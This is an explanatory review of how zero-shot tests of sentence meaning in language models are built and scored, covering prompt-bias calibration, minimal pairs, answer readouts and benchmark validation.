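# Zero-Shot Tests of Semantic Interpretation in Language Models, and Calibration Against Prompt Bias

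## What a zero-shot test of interpretation is

A zero-shot test of semantic interpretation checks whether a language model can work out what a sentence means. The tester gives the model a sentence and a question about it, such as whether the sentence implies or rules out another claim, and compares the reply with the answer a competent speaker would give. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt, the text given to the model, contains no solved examples of the task. The score depends partly on the model's grasp of meaning and partly on tendencies unrelated to the sentence, above all a bias towards certain answer words. Researchers have developed a family of corrections, known as calibration, to remove that bias.

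### From tokens to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) treat the probability of a token given its context as the basic unit of everything such a model computes. To write a reply, the system picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

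Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes how the network gets from a prompt to an answer. The network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every position in the prompt. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the last position after the final layer. If a prompt presents a sentence and then a question, information about the sentence can therefore reach the answer only through the positions that follow the sentence.

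The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. These products quickly become tiny, so researchers add log-probabilities instead. With natural logarithms, the log-probability is 0 for a probability of 1, about −0.11 for 0.90, about −0.36 for 0.70 and about −4.6 for 0.01.

A prompt for a test of interpretation can be very short: "Nadia managed to open the safe. Did Nadia open the safe? Answer Yes or No." Yes and No are the labels, the fixed answers that the test allows. Prompts for other classification tasks often contain more. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models sort users' requests by purpose. Its zero-shot prompts consist of a role description, the full list of valid labels, an instruction about the output and the request itself.

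A few-shot prompt would place other sentences, with their correct answers, before the one about Nadia. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, defined few-shot prompts as typically holding 10 to 100 examples, one-shot prompts as holding one, and zero-shot prompts as holding only an instruction in plain language. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a task, updates them on thousands of labelled examples or more.

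### What interpretation covers

The best-known test items concern entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. For example, "Omar sold his bicycle to Lena" entails "Lena bought a bicycle". Natural language inference is the task of labeling a pair of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Implicature is what a speaker means without saying it. In an example from *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023), Esther asks Juan whether he is having fun, and he replies with the question in the title, meaning yes. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) shows a model missing an implicature. When asked "Have you seen my phone?", an early OpenAI model said it had, which answered the literal question but missed the request for help. Models have improved a good deal since, and by the time of *Implicature in Interaction* (2025),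 some leading ones came close to human performance on selected implicature benchmarks, while smaller ones often still interpreted the words literally.

Figurative language also requires a nonliteral reading. For example, "the new manager is a bulldozer" describes a person who pushes past objections. Noun compounds require the reader to supply the relation between their parts, since olive oil is made from olives but baby oil is for use on babies. Quantifier scope concerns sentences such as "every student read a book", which is true whether all the students read the same book or each read a different one. Event plausibility concerns whether a described event makes sense in the world. Hu and Levy used 395 pairs of sentences that differ only in the last word, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".

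These phenomena differ in how firm the right answer is. An entailment holds whenever the first sentence is true. Juan could cancel the implicature by adding that he is rather bored. A scope question may have two correct answers, and plausibility comes in degrees.

### Nadia and the safe

"Nadia managed to open the safe" entails that she opened it, while "Nadia failed to open the safe" entails that she didn't. The two sentences form a minimal pair because they differ in only one word, which changes the right answer to "Did Nadia open the safe?"

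Linguists disagree about what implicative verbs, such as "manage to", contribute to a sentence's meaning. On the traditional analysis, which *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) credits to Lauri Karttunen's work of 1971, "managed to open" adds nothing to the truth conditions of "opened". On newer analyses, it also asserts that some causal factor behind the opening came about. "Nadia managed to open the safe" entails that she opened it on either account, so the sentence is a good test item despite the disagreement.

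Suppose a model reads each sentence and is then asked whether Nadia opened the safe. In this invented example, it gives Yes a probability of 0.90 after "managed" and 0.70 after "failed", and No the remainder. If we take the more probable label as its answer, the model answers Yes both times and scores 50%, the same as if it ignored the sentences. But it does use them, because replacing "managed" with "failed" lowers the probability of Yes by 0.20, which is the right direction. With a cut-off of 0.80 instead of 0.50, both answers would be right.

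### Evidence plus preference

A simple model makes sense of this pattern. It splits a label's score into evidence from the item and a preference that was there already. For two labels the natural scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

log-odds of Yes = evidence from the item + preference for Yes

A log-odds of zero means the labels are equally likely. The "managed" sentence has log-odds of log(0.90/0.10), about 2.20, and the "failed" sentence has log-odds of log(0.70/0.30), about 0.85. If the two sentences carry equally strong evidence in opposite directions, the preference is the midpoint of the two log-odds, 1.52, and the evidence is +0.67 for "managed" and −0.67 for "failed". Without the preference, the probability of Yes would be about 0.66 after the first sentence and 0.34 after the second.

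Without the assumption of equal strength, there are three unknowns and only two measured scores, so anyone who wants to subtract a preference needs an outside way to estimate it. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) shows that the standard calibration methods all compare the log-odds with a reference point but differ in how they obtain it.

A prompt can shift all of a model's scores toward one label while leaving the inputs in roughly the right order. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, plotted the probability that GPT-3 gave to the label Positive for a set of film reviews. Under one prompt, the model called far too many reviews positive at the usual cut-off of 0.50, but a cut-off of 0.68 would have classified 94% of them correctly. Guo and Yuan gave five models prompts with eight solved examples and varied the pair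 of words that served as labels. In 45 combinations of model and word pair, one label won on at least 80% of the inputs. Subtracting a single constant in each combination balanced the two labels in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores held no information about the input once the constant was removed, but accuracy alone had not distinguished these cases from the other 36.

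Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to separate an observer's sensitivity from their criterion. The criterion is the threshold that the evidence must pass before the observer reports a signal. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence for signal and for noise lies, relative to its spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models that must decide whether an action is warranted. On one tool-use benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. The paper also uses questions in which the same tool helps in one situation and harms in another. A model that ignores the situation gives both questions the same score, while one that is merely permissive may answer Yes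 to both but still score the right one higher.

A model's preference for answering No may come from requiring strong evidence for Yes or from a bias towards the word No itself. To separate these causes, Dong and colleagues reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that a bias towards No would favour using the tool. This bias explained nearly all of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models. The other 12 were still cautious even after this bias was accounted for. A single preference term combines both causes, so it is adequate for correcting scores but explains them poorly.

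Other failures cannot come from a preference for one answer. Laubrock points out that such a bias shifts every item alike, so it cannot make the evidence for an answer stronger on the items where that answer is wrong. In Laubrock's pilot work, models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages, and the confidence ratings of the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, ordered the messages worse than chance. In the Nadia example, a model would fail this way if it gave Yes 0.70 after "managed" and 0.90 after "failed", and no constant correction could fix that. The evidence term also covers only the information that reaches the answer. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of several models, and these could tell almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true, although some of the same models did not use that information in their answers. Hu and Levy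 had warned in 2023 that a wrong reply to a prompted question does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. The result of a test therefore depends heavily on the readout, the rule that turns a model's output into an answer.

### Two senses of calibration

Zhao and colleagues chose the word "calibration" by analogy with measuring instruments. A kitchen scale that shows 50 grams when empty adds 50 grams to everything, so it must be zeroed. To measure a model's bias in a similar way, they used an input with no content. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with one negative and one positive example, and put "N/A" where the film review should go. An unbiased model would have scored it 50% Positive, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. Calibration in this sense estimates the bias and removes it from the scores of real items.

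In the older, statistical sense, calibration is how well confidence matches outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) applies this sense to zero-shot classifiers. It measures calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and by the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Zhao and colleagues say that this kind of calibration is not their goal. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, also distinguishes its measure of lopsided predictions from probabilistic calibration.

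A model can have no lean toward either label and still be poorly calibrated in the statistical sense. For example, it might pick Yes and No equally often, give its choice a probability of 0.99 each time, and be right on 80% of the items for each label. This model needs no zeroing, but it is badly overconfident. A model can also have both properties without interpreting anything, as it would if it gave Yes a probability of 0.50 on every item of a test where half the correct answers are Yes and half are No. In work on prompt bias, "calibration" means the zeroing.

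### Why testers dropped the examples

Few-shot prompts were necessary at first because base models, which have only learned to continue text, handle a bare question poorly. Testers therefore gave them a pattern of examples to continue. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, removed this need. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert recalls that his team still mixed few-shot and zero-shot prompts in the summer of 2024, and that by early 2025 zero-shot testing was nearly universal for instruction-tuned models. In the notes to its test library *simple-evals*, OpenAI calls few-shot and role-playing prompts "carryovers" from the testing of base models and argues that simple instructions better reflect real use. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that even improved examples brought strong models little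 or no gain on mathematics problems.

Another reason to leave examples out of a test of interpretation is that they can teach the task. If a few solved items paired "failed" with No, a model could answer the question about Nadia by matching words. Examples also disturb the preference term. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the order of four solved film reviews, the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. Three positive examples followed by a negative one made it answer Negative nearly 90% of the time.

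Zero-shot tests still have other problems. Models can favour particular words even without examples. Guo and Yuan's five models favoured "circle" over "square" as a label, with average probabilities between 0.70 and 0.83. Results also depend on how the instruction is worded. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that accuracy was over five points lower on average with valid instructions that the models had not seen in training. An instruction alone can also leave the task unclear, and Brown and colleagues conceded that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard" even for people.

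A model may also have seen examples of the task in training, even if the prompt contains none. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), an early study of instruction tuning, therefore counted a test of entailment as zero-shot only if the instruction tuning had included no entailment datasets. Few current models could meet that standard, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a test is no longer zero-shot once a benchmark's training examples have entered the pretraining data. Removing exact copies does not solve the problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half the model had never seen. When they mixed in such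 equivalents at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. Their benchmarks tested reasoning and programming, so the size of the effect on tests of interpretation is unknown. Outsiders can look for such duplicates only if the developer publishes the training data, as Olmo's did.

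## How the test items are built

A model that reads "Nadia managed to open the safe" may correctly answer Yes when asked whether she opened it. It may have understood "managed to", but it may also have guessed, preferred the word Yes, or assumed that people in stories about safes usually open them. A single item cannot separate these explanations. Test builders therefore write a set of items for which each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers.

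### Contrasts and pairs

Test builders start with a difference in meaning narrow enough for competent speakers to agree on its effect. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) uses nine constructions, grammatical patterns that carry a meaning of their own. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder, whoever the two people are. "She kicked the ball" means that her foot reached it, but "She kicked at the ball" leaves that open. A wrong answer to such an item points to a particular gap in the model's understanding, whereas a wrong answer about a long passage could come from anything in the passage.

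The next step is to turn the contrast into minimal pairs. The "managed" and "failed" sentences have the same topic and length and nearly all the same words, so these shared features can't explain a difference between the two answers.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022) applied this design to metaphor in *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*. They paid crowd workers to write pairs of metaphors with opposed meanings, along with a plain statement of each meaning. In one pair, a woman's commitment is as sturdy as oak or as sturdy as plywood, and the possible readings are that she was committed or uncommitted. Each reading is right for one metaphor and wrong for the other, so a model that always picks the same reading gets only half the items right. The workers also had to invent metaphors that would rarely appear in print, which makes it less likely that a model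 has memorised the meaning. The resulting test, Fig-QA, has 1,146 test items.

Pairs are most informative when a model gets credit only for getting both members right. A model that ignores the metaphor and always picks the likelier-sounding reading scores 50% on single items but zero on pairs. On Fig-QA, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 called Curie got 65% of single items right but only 17% of pairs, while people got 90% of pairs. The two GPT-3 figures seem inconsistent, because anyone who gets 65% of paired items right must get both members right in at least 30% of pairs, so the pair score may have been counted differently. More direct evidence that GPT-3 favors likelier-sounding readings is the correlation of 0.74 that Liu and colleagues found between the probability it gave a reading after the metaphor and the probability it gave the same reading without the metaphor.

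CxMP adds two further variations to its pairs. One item reads "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" and continues with a statement about who provided the receipt. One variation swaps the two names, which exposes a model that picks Gianna regardless of her role. The other changes the statement to be about who received the receipt, which exposes a model that always picks the first name. The test also repeats its items with common nouns, female names, male names and labels such as "Name B". Common nouns can give the answer away, since a model could work out who taught whom from the fact that teachers usually teach students, without using the grammar. When Oba and Sugawara tested the open model OLMo 2 at different points in its training, the gaps between such versions started small, grew and then shrank. They take this to mean that the model began with random answers, moved on to shortcuts and only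 later became accurate.

### Separating meaning from knowledge of the world

Sometimes one answer is more plausible than the other regardless of the sentence. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that lifting the huge rock is harder, but a model could use common sense to choose the right continuation without knowing what "let alone" means.

Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, dealt with this problem for four rare expressions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". They wrote about 3,500 pairs for each expression. Every sentence has a control in which a plain "or" replaces the expression, as in "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one". They then measured how far each version tilts the model towards the plausible continuation:

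tilt = log-probability of the plausible continuation − log-probability of the implausible one

The model gets the item right if the tilt is greater after "let alone" than after "or". Suppose the tilt is 1.5 after "or" and 2.3 after "let alone". The 1.5, measured without "let alone", estimates the model's existing preference about rocks, and the extra 0.8 is the effect of the expression. A model that ignored the expression would show only random differences and would pass about half the items.

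Other items reverse the scale. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" sounds odd, but it implies that lifting the tiny rock is harder. In these items, "let alone" should shift the model's answer away from common sense. Pythia-12b, an open model with 12 billion parameters, passed many of them too, though fewer than when the meaning and common sense agreed. Two smaller models relied more on common sense.

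An earlier test used sentences such as "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate". A model could fail that item because it did not know the expression or because it could not rank colours by weight. Scivetti and colleagues therefore built their items with adjectives such as "tiny" and "huge", which have a natural order. They tested 36 models. Those with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance, with one exception, but a few models with about 400 million passed 90% of the items. Models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up all failed.

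Word statistics are another rival explanation, because a model may have seen enough phrases like "soup spoon" and "swamp plant" to interpret a new compound by analogy with its individual words. Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, tried to separate such analogies from knowledge of concepts. Psycholinguists had found that people interpret a new compound according to the kind of thing it names. If the thing is man-made, as in "stew skillet", they tend to read the first noun as describing how people make or use it. If it is natural, as in "swamp squash", they tend to read the first noun as giving an essential property, such as where it grows.

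In the first experiment, researchers asked GPT-3 to explain 38 such compounds and sorted its explanations by type, without seeing which prompt had produced each one. Under the best prompt and settings, the mix of types correlated at 0.93 with the mix in people's explanations. A second experiment used compounds that shared no words with the first set, in case GPT-3 had seen the published data, and got similar results.

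The third experiment replaced the words with nonsense strings. For example, the prompt defined a "gmtomflxri" as a tropical yellow fruit and a "putrlv" as a piece of furniture, and GPT-3 had to explain what a "gmtomflxri putrlv" is. The correlation fell to 0.105. GPT-3 also gave many unusable answers, and about 30% of those reversed the two nouns, in effect describing a banana table as a kind of banana.

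This result counts against the idea that GPT-3 applied the general pattern, but it could have other causes. The strings are unpronounceable and hard to process, and the human figures come from compounds of real words, so nobody knows how people would have done on the nonsense version. CxMP avoids the first problem by using invented words that look like English and by keeping articles and endings such as "-ed". Even so, the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, fell sharply on all four constructions tested this way, to slightly above chance.

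### The answer format

The simplest format is a choice between Yes and No. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis and colleagues used it to test implicatures from an existing collection of dialogues. In one item, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and he replies that he has to work. The tester completes the text once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes", and the model passes if it gives the "no" version a higher probability. Since the two versions differ in only one word, their length and style cannot affect the comparison.

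Even this format can lower a model's score. One model from the company Cohere scored 60.2% with no examples and 72.8% with one. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with random labels on the examples, the scores did not drop, so the example had apparently helped the model with the format rather than with implicature.

Natural language inference adds a third option, "neutral", which catches models that treat anything plausible as entailed. It also requires the model to know what the three labels mean, which is one reason Oba and Sugawara avoided it when comparing very small models with large ones. The choice of format can greatly affect scores. Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa, an older model already trained on inference tasks, on Fig-QA. It scored 50% when it could use all three labels and 66% when it had to choose between the two readings.

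Choosing between continuations, as in CxMP, works with any model that assigns probabilities to text, even one that cannot follow instructions. Multiple-choice questions with lettered options suit chat models, and having four options lowers the accuracy expected from guessing to 25%, but this format introduces a bias toward certain letters and positions.

All these formats show the model the right answer somewhere. Asking for free text removes that help but makes marking harder. Coil and Shwartz (2023) found this in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, when they asked models to paraphrase noun compounds. Standard automatic metrics, which compare a paraphrase with reference answers, ranked a small model trained on the task above GPT-3, but human judges accepted 96% of GPT-3's paraphrases and 65% of the small model's. The small model had learned the style of the reference answers,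 so it explained "reflex action" as an "action performed to perform reflexes". GPT-3 saw ten solved examples in its prompt, so its score is a few-shot result.

Scope sentences such as "Every child climbed a tree" have no single right answer, since the children may have climbed different trees or the same one. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested them with a method from psycholinguistics. They wrote two stories for each of 60 English sentences, one favouring each reading, and did the same in Chinese. They then measured how improbable the sentence was under each model after each story, and compared the results with people's ratings of how well the sentence fitted. Because the sentence stays the same, its wording cannot explain the difference, although the wording of the stories might. The seven models were small, with at most 7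 billion parameters. Most matched the human preference for the reading with different trees. With "A child climbed every tree", most favoured the reading with several children, whereas people prefer the reading with one child.

### Balancing labels and varying templates

If 70% of the right answers in a test are Yes, a model that always answers Yes scores 70%. Builders can prevent this by making each label correct equally often. For the version of the implicature test in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, builders discarded items until Yes and No were equally common. Ruis and colleagues instead drew 600 items at random from the same source. Random guessing on their test scores 50% on average, but a model that always gives the more common label can do better.

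The words inside the answers need balancing too. "Easier" is more common than "harder", so Scivetti and colleagues made each the right answer equally often. They also varied whether the continuation mentions the two objects in the same order as the first sentence, because a model might be biased toward keeping that order.

A template is the fixed wording that surrounds each item. With only one template, a good score might depend on that template's particular wording. The implicature test uses six templates. Three present the exchange as a running sentence, and three as a form with fields for the question, the response and the meaning. The standard deviation of the scores across templates ranged from 0.3 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

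### Checking the items with people

If the answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for interpreting a sentence correctly. Ruis and colleagues gave every item to five native speakers, along with a few trivial questions to catch anyone not paying attention. On 30 of the 600 items, at most one of the five agreed with the key, and the researchers judged that 18 of these were mislabelled. In one of them, the answer "I'm drowning in work" to the question "Are you busy?" is labelled as meaning no.

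Researchers disagree about whether to keep ambiguous items. The BIG-bench builders removed those they considered ambiguous. Ruis and colleagues kept them, because implicatures are ambiguous by nature and people usually understand them anyway. Their participants scored 92.8% on the items that both tests include and 71.9% on those that BIG-bench left out. Removing the harder items makes the answer key clearer, but the test then covers less of what people do in conversation.

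Other checks catch faults that a human score alone would not reveal. Coil and Shwartz found 32 noun compounds that appeared in both the training and the test data of a standard dataset. They also removed vague paraphrases such as "drawing of chalk", because these reveal little about how the two nouns are related. They replaced the original scoring, under which a system could do moderately well by giving the same few generic paraphrases for every compound. For Fig-QA, three of the researchers read all 13,324 submissions and kept 10,256.

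CxMP has about 43,000 pairs, too many for volunteers to check in full. Oba and Sugawara had three people judge each of 896 items, and the majority agreed with the answer key on 96.65% of them. Agreement was much lower for sentences like "She kicked at the ball", where the majority matched the key on only 68% of items. A model that does badly on that construction may disagree with the key no more often than many speakers do.

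### Language models as validators

Human checks are slow and expensive, so builders have an incentive to use language models instead. Tang and Qu (2026) tested the effect of this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. They took sentence pairs from an English and a Quebec French collection that publish every human judgement. In each pair, one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna validated the pairs, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating the two separately. A model flagged a pair when its verdict did not support the official label.

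On the English pairs, the validators that made a direct choice missed most of the bad labels. For 19 pairs, at most half of the human judges chose the intended sentence. The validators caught between 9% and 20% of these, while a single human judge caught 47%. The validators agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of all the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but a validator that accepted every label would have agreed on about 94%.

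The false alarms were more damaging. Tang and Qu scored ten open models on the pairs whose labels people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs flagged by Gemini's ratings than on accepted pairs. It was also lower on flagged pairs for all 70 combinations of tested model and validator. In one French pair about a painter's oils and watercolours, 92% of the Quebec judges preferred the word "matériaux" to "médiums". Every validator flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models agreed with the judges.

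Deleting the flagged pairs therefore removes many of the items that people get right and models get wrong. This deletion raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference. The ranking of the models barely changed. The effect appeared again in Dutch, under a plan fixed in advance, but it was smaller, with a gap of 13.4 points and a gain of 1.6 points over random deletion.

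Part of the gap arises because some pairs are hard for everyone. Pairs that a single human judge rejected were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but their data cannot confirm this. They tested only acceptability judgements and models with up to 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown how large the effect is for questions about meaning or for the strongest models. They recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

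The finding bears on CxMP, whose sentences GPT-5 wrote. A language model then checked whether each sentence matched its continuation, and only the pairs that passed counted towards the scores. When Oba and Sugawara later tested GPT-5 itself, it got most constructions right, while 70-billion-parameter open models still failed some. The human check shows that most of the surviving items are sound, but it cannot recover good items that the filter removed, so GPT-5's score may be somewhat too high.

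### Chance levels, human baselines and current scores

Interpreting a score requires a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% for two balanced options and 25% for getting both members of a pair right. A guesser's score also varies by chance. On 600 two-choice items, it has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points and will usually fall between 46% and 54%. On 56 items, the usual range is roughly 37% to 63%, so a score of 60% on a single small category is weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing.

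The ceiling is what people score under the same conditions. It is rarely 100%, partly because some answer keys are wrong and partly because people misread items. People averaged 86.2% on the implicature test. On Fig-QA, ten volunteers, mostly graduate students, averaged 94.4%. Half were not native English speakers, so the ceiling for native speakers might be a little higher.

Early models scored much closer to chance than later ones. GPT-3 scored 57.7% on the implicature test without examples. GPT-4 reached 81.8% in 2023, and 86.5% when its prompt included five examples with worked reasoning, which matched the human average. The largest GPT-3 model scored 68.4% on Fig-QA, while the best result on Fig-QA's metaphors in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) was about 89%.

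*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) tests newer models on several kinds of implicature. On invented conversations, the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81%, while people scored 91%. On naturally occurring conversations, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%, while people scored 78%. These items differ from the earlier ones, so the scores are not evidence that models have got worse since GPT-4.

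Google's Gemma 3 27B got a perfect score on implicatures from "some" to "not all", matching people. But when the researchers withheld the speaker's words as a control, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got all of these items right, so a perfect score on them is not evidence that a model interpreted what the speaker said.

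## What counts as the model's answer

The same model can give different answers to the same item, depending on which readout the tester chooses.

### One item, five readouts

Suppose the prompt is "The new manager is a bulldozer. What is the new manager like?" Option A is "strong", and option B, the correct answer, is "someone who pushes past objections".

- **Whole string.** The tester places each option after the question and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The prompt doesn't list the options.
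- **Token average.** The tester divides that sum by the number of tokens in the option.
- **Option letter.** The prompt lists both options, and the tester compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token.
- **Written text.** The model writes a reply, and a person or a program decides which option it matches.
- **Text after reasoning.** The model writes out intermediate steps first, and only its final answer counts.

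In this invented example, the five readouts disagree:

| Readout | A: "strong" | B: "someone who pushes past objections" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole string | −3.0 | −10.5 | A |
| Token average | −3.0 (one token) | −2.1 (five tokens) | B |
| Option letter | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| Written text | "The manager is forceful." | (same reply) | Unclear |
| Text after reasoning | "Bulldozers push things aside, so B." | (same reply) | B |

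The whole-string readout penalises long answers because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. Averaging removes this penalty but can favour long answers that contain predictable words, such as "objections" after "pushes past". The letter readout avoids both problems but is affected by any bias towards the letter A.

Reasoning makes the answer depend on text that the model has just produced. The overall probability of answer B is then an average over all the reasoning texts the model might write:

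P(B | question) = sum over reasoning texts r of P(r | question) × P(B | question, r)

Once a text has concluded "so B", the model gives the letter B a probability near 1, which makes that probability a poor measure of how strongly the original sentence supported B.

Real models show similar disagreements. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, tested four models on irony, metaphor, indirect speech and four other phenomena. Option labels gave the best results for three of the models. For the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, written answers did best and whole strings also beat labels. For the older text-davinci-002, the best readout changed from one phenomenon to the next. A researcher who tries several readouts and reports the best one can therefore overstate a model's ability without meaning to. Tsvilodub and colleagues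 suggest registering the analysis in advance. They also asked the models for ratings on a five-point scale, which took more computation and brought no clear benefit.

### Competition between wordings

Length is only one reason why a correct answer can have a low probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate another with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options include "coffee cup", "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model that interprets the question correctly will give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. Probabilities must add up to 1, so every common synonym leaves less for the rare wording on the list. They call this surface form competition. In another example, GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation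 in North America, but chose "Canada" when the other option read "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to measure how much the question raises the probability of each answer. They divide the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short phrase that fits the task but leaves out the question, such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the domain conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

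PMI = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | short domain phrase)

In the bulldozer example, suppose that after "The manager is" alone, "strong" has a log-probability of −2.5 and the longer answer has −16.0. The PMI of "strong" is −3.0 + 2.5 = −0.5, so the metaphor makes it slightly less likely. The PMI of the longer answer is −10.5 + 16.0 = 5.5, so the metaphor makes it about 245 times more likely, and B counts as the model's answer. Calibration by neutral input uses a similar subtraction to correct the scores of a fixed set of labels.

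The correction can help or harm. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The "phrase only" column shows what happens when the tester picks the likeliest answer after the short phrase, without the question:

| Test | Chance | Phrase only | Whole string | Token average | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
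| RTE (entailment) | 50 | 47.3 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 64.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The phrase-only scores help explain the pattern. On OpenBookQA, the wrong options tend to have likelier wordings, so removing that advantage helps a great deal. On HellaSwag, the right option often has the likelier wording, because an older model wrote the wrong continuations and many are odd even without the context. Dividing by the baseline removes that useful information. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which gives whole-string scoring an advantage.

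PMI did best on most of the 16 test sets, but surface form competition may not be the reason. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions. Normally the model scores two endings for "The bar closed because": "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, it scores the single ending "the bar closed" after each possible cause, so no two wordings compete. If competition were the main problem, whole-string scoring should do better on the reversed questions. Its accuracy rose for only four of the eight models, and fell from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

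### Asking about language instead of measuring it

With any of these readouts, a tester can either measure which of two sentences is more probable or ask the model which is better. Hu and Levy compared these approaches. Their direct method compares the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", without posing a question. They set it against three prompts. The first poses the question of which word is likelier to come next and then gives the unfinished sentence, so the answer still follows its natural context. The second uses the same order but phrases the request as an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant". The third puts the sentence before the question, so the answer comes after the word "Answer:" instead of after the sentence.

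They ran four experiments:

- Predicting the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple factual sentences and 222 from recent news articles.
- Choosing the more plausible of two last words, using 395 pairs.
- Judging whether a single sentence is good English, using 735 pairs that differ in grammar.
- Choosing the better sentence from each of those 735 pairs.

The six models were three sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model, and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every case. Its results correlated less with the prompted ones as the task and the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. Prompting worked better when the prompt included both sentences of a pair than when it presented each alone. In a small Mandarin follow-up with one GPT-3.5 model, however, prompting scored about 80% on sentence comparison and direct measurement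 only 60%.

In the third experiment, the prompted method was stricter than the direct method. The direct method only compares the two sentences with each other, while the prompted method requires Yes to be more likely than No for the good sentence and less likely for the bad one. As in the Nadia example, a model can rank the two sentences correctly and still score only 50% with the prompted method. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore come from a bias towards one label.

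Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to strings reflect its competence, the linguist's term for underlying knowledge, and that its replies are performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against applying this distinction to language models, because a person can correct a slip when given more time but a model cannot. Hu and Levy respond that models sometimes correct their errors if they can write out their reasoning first.

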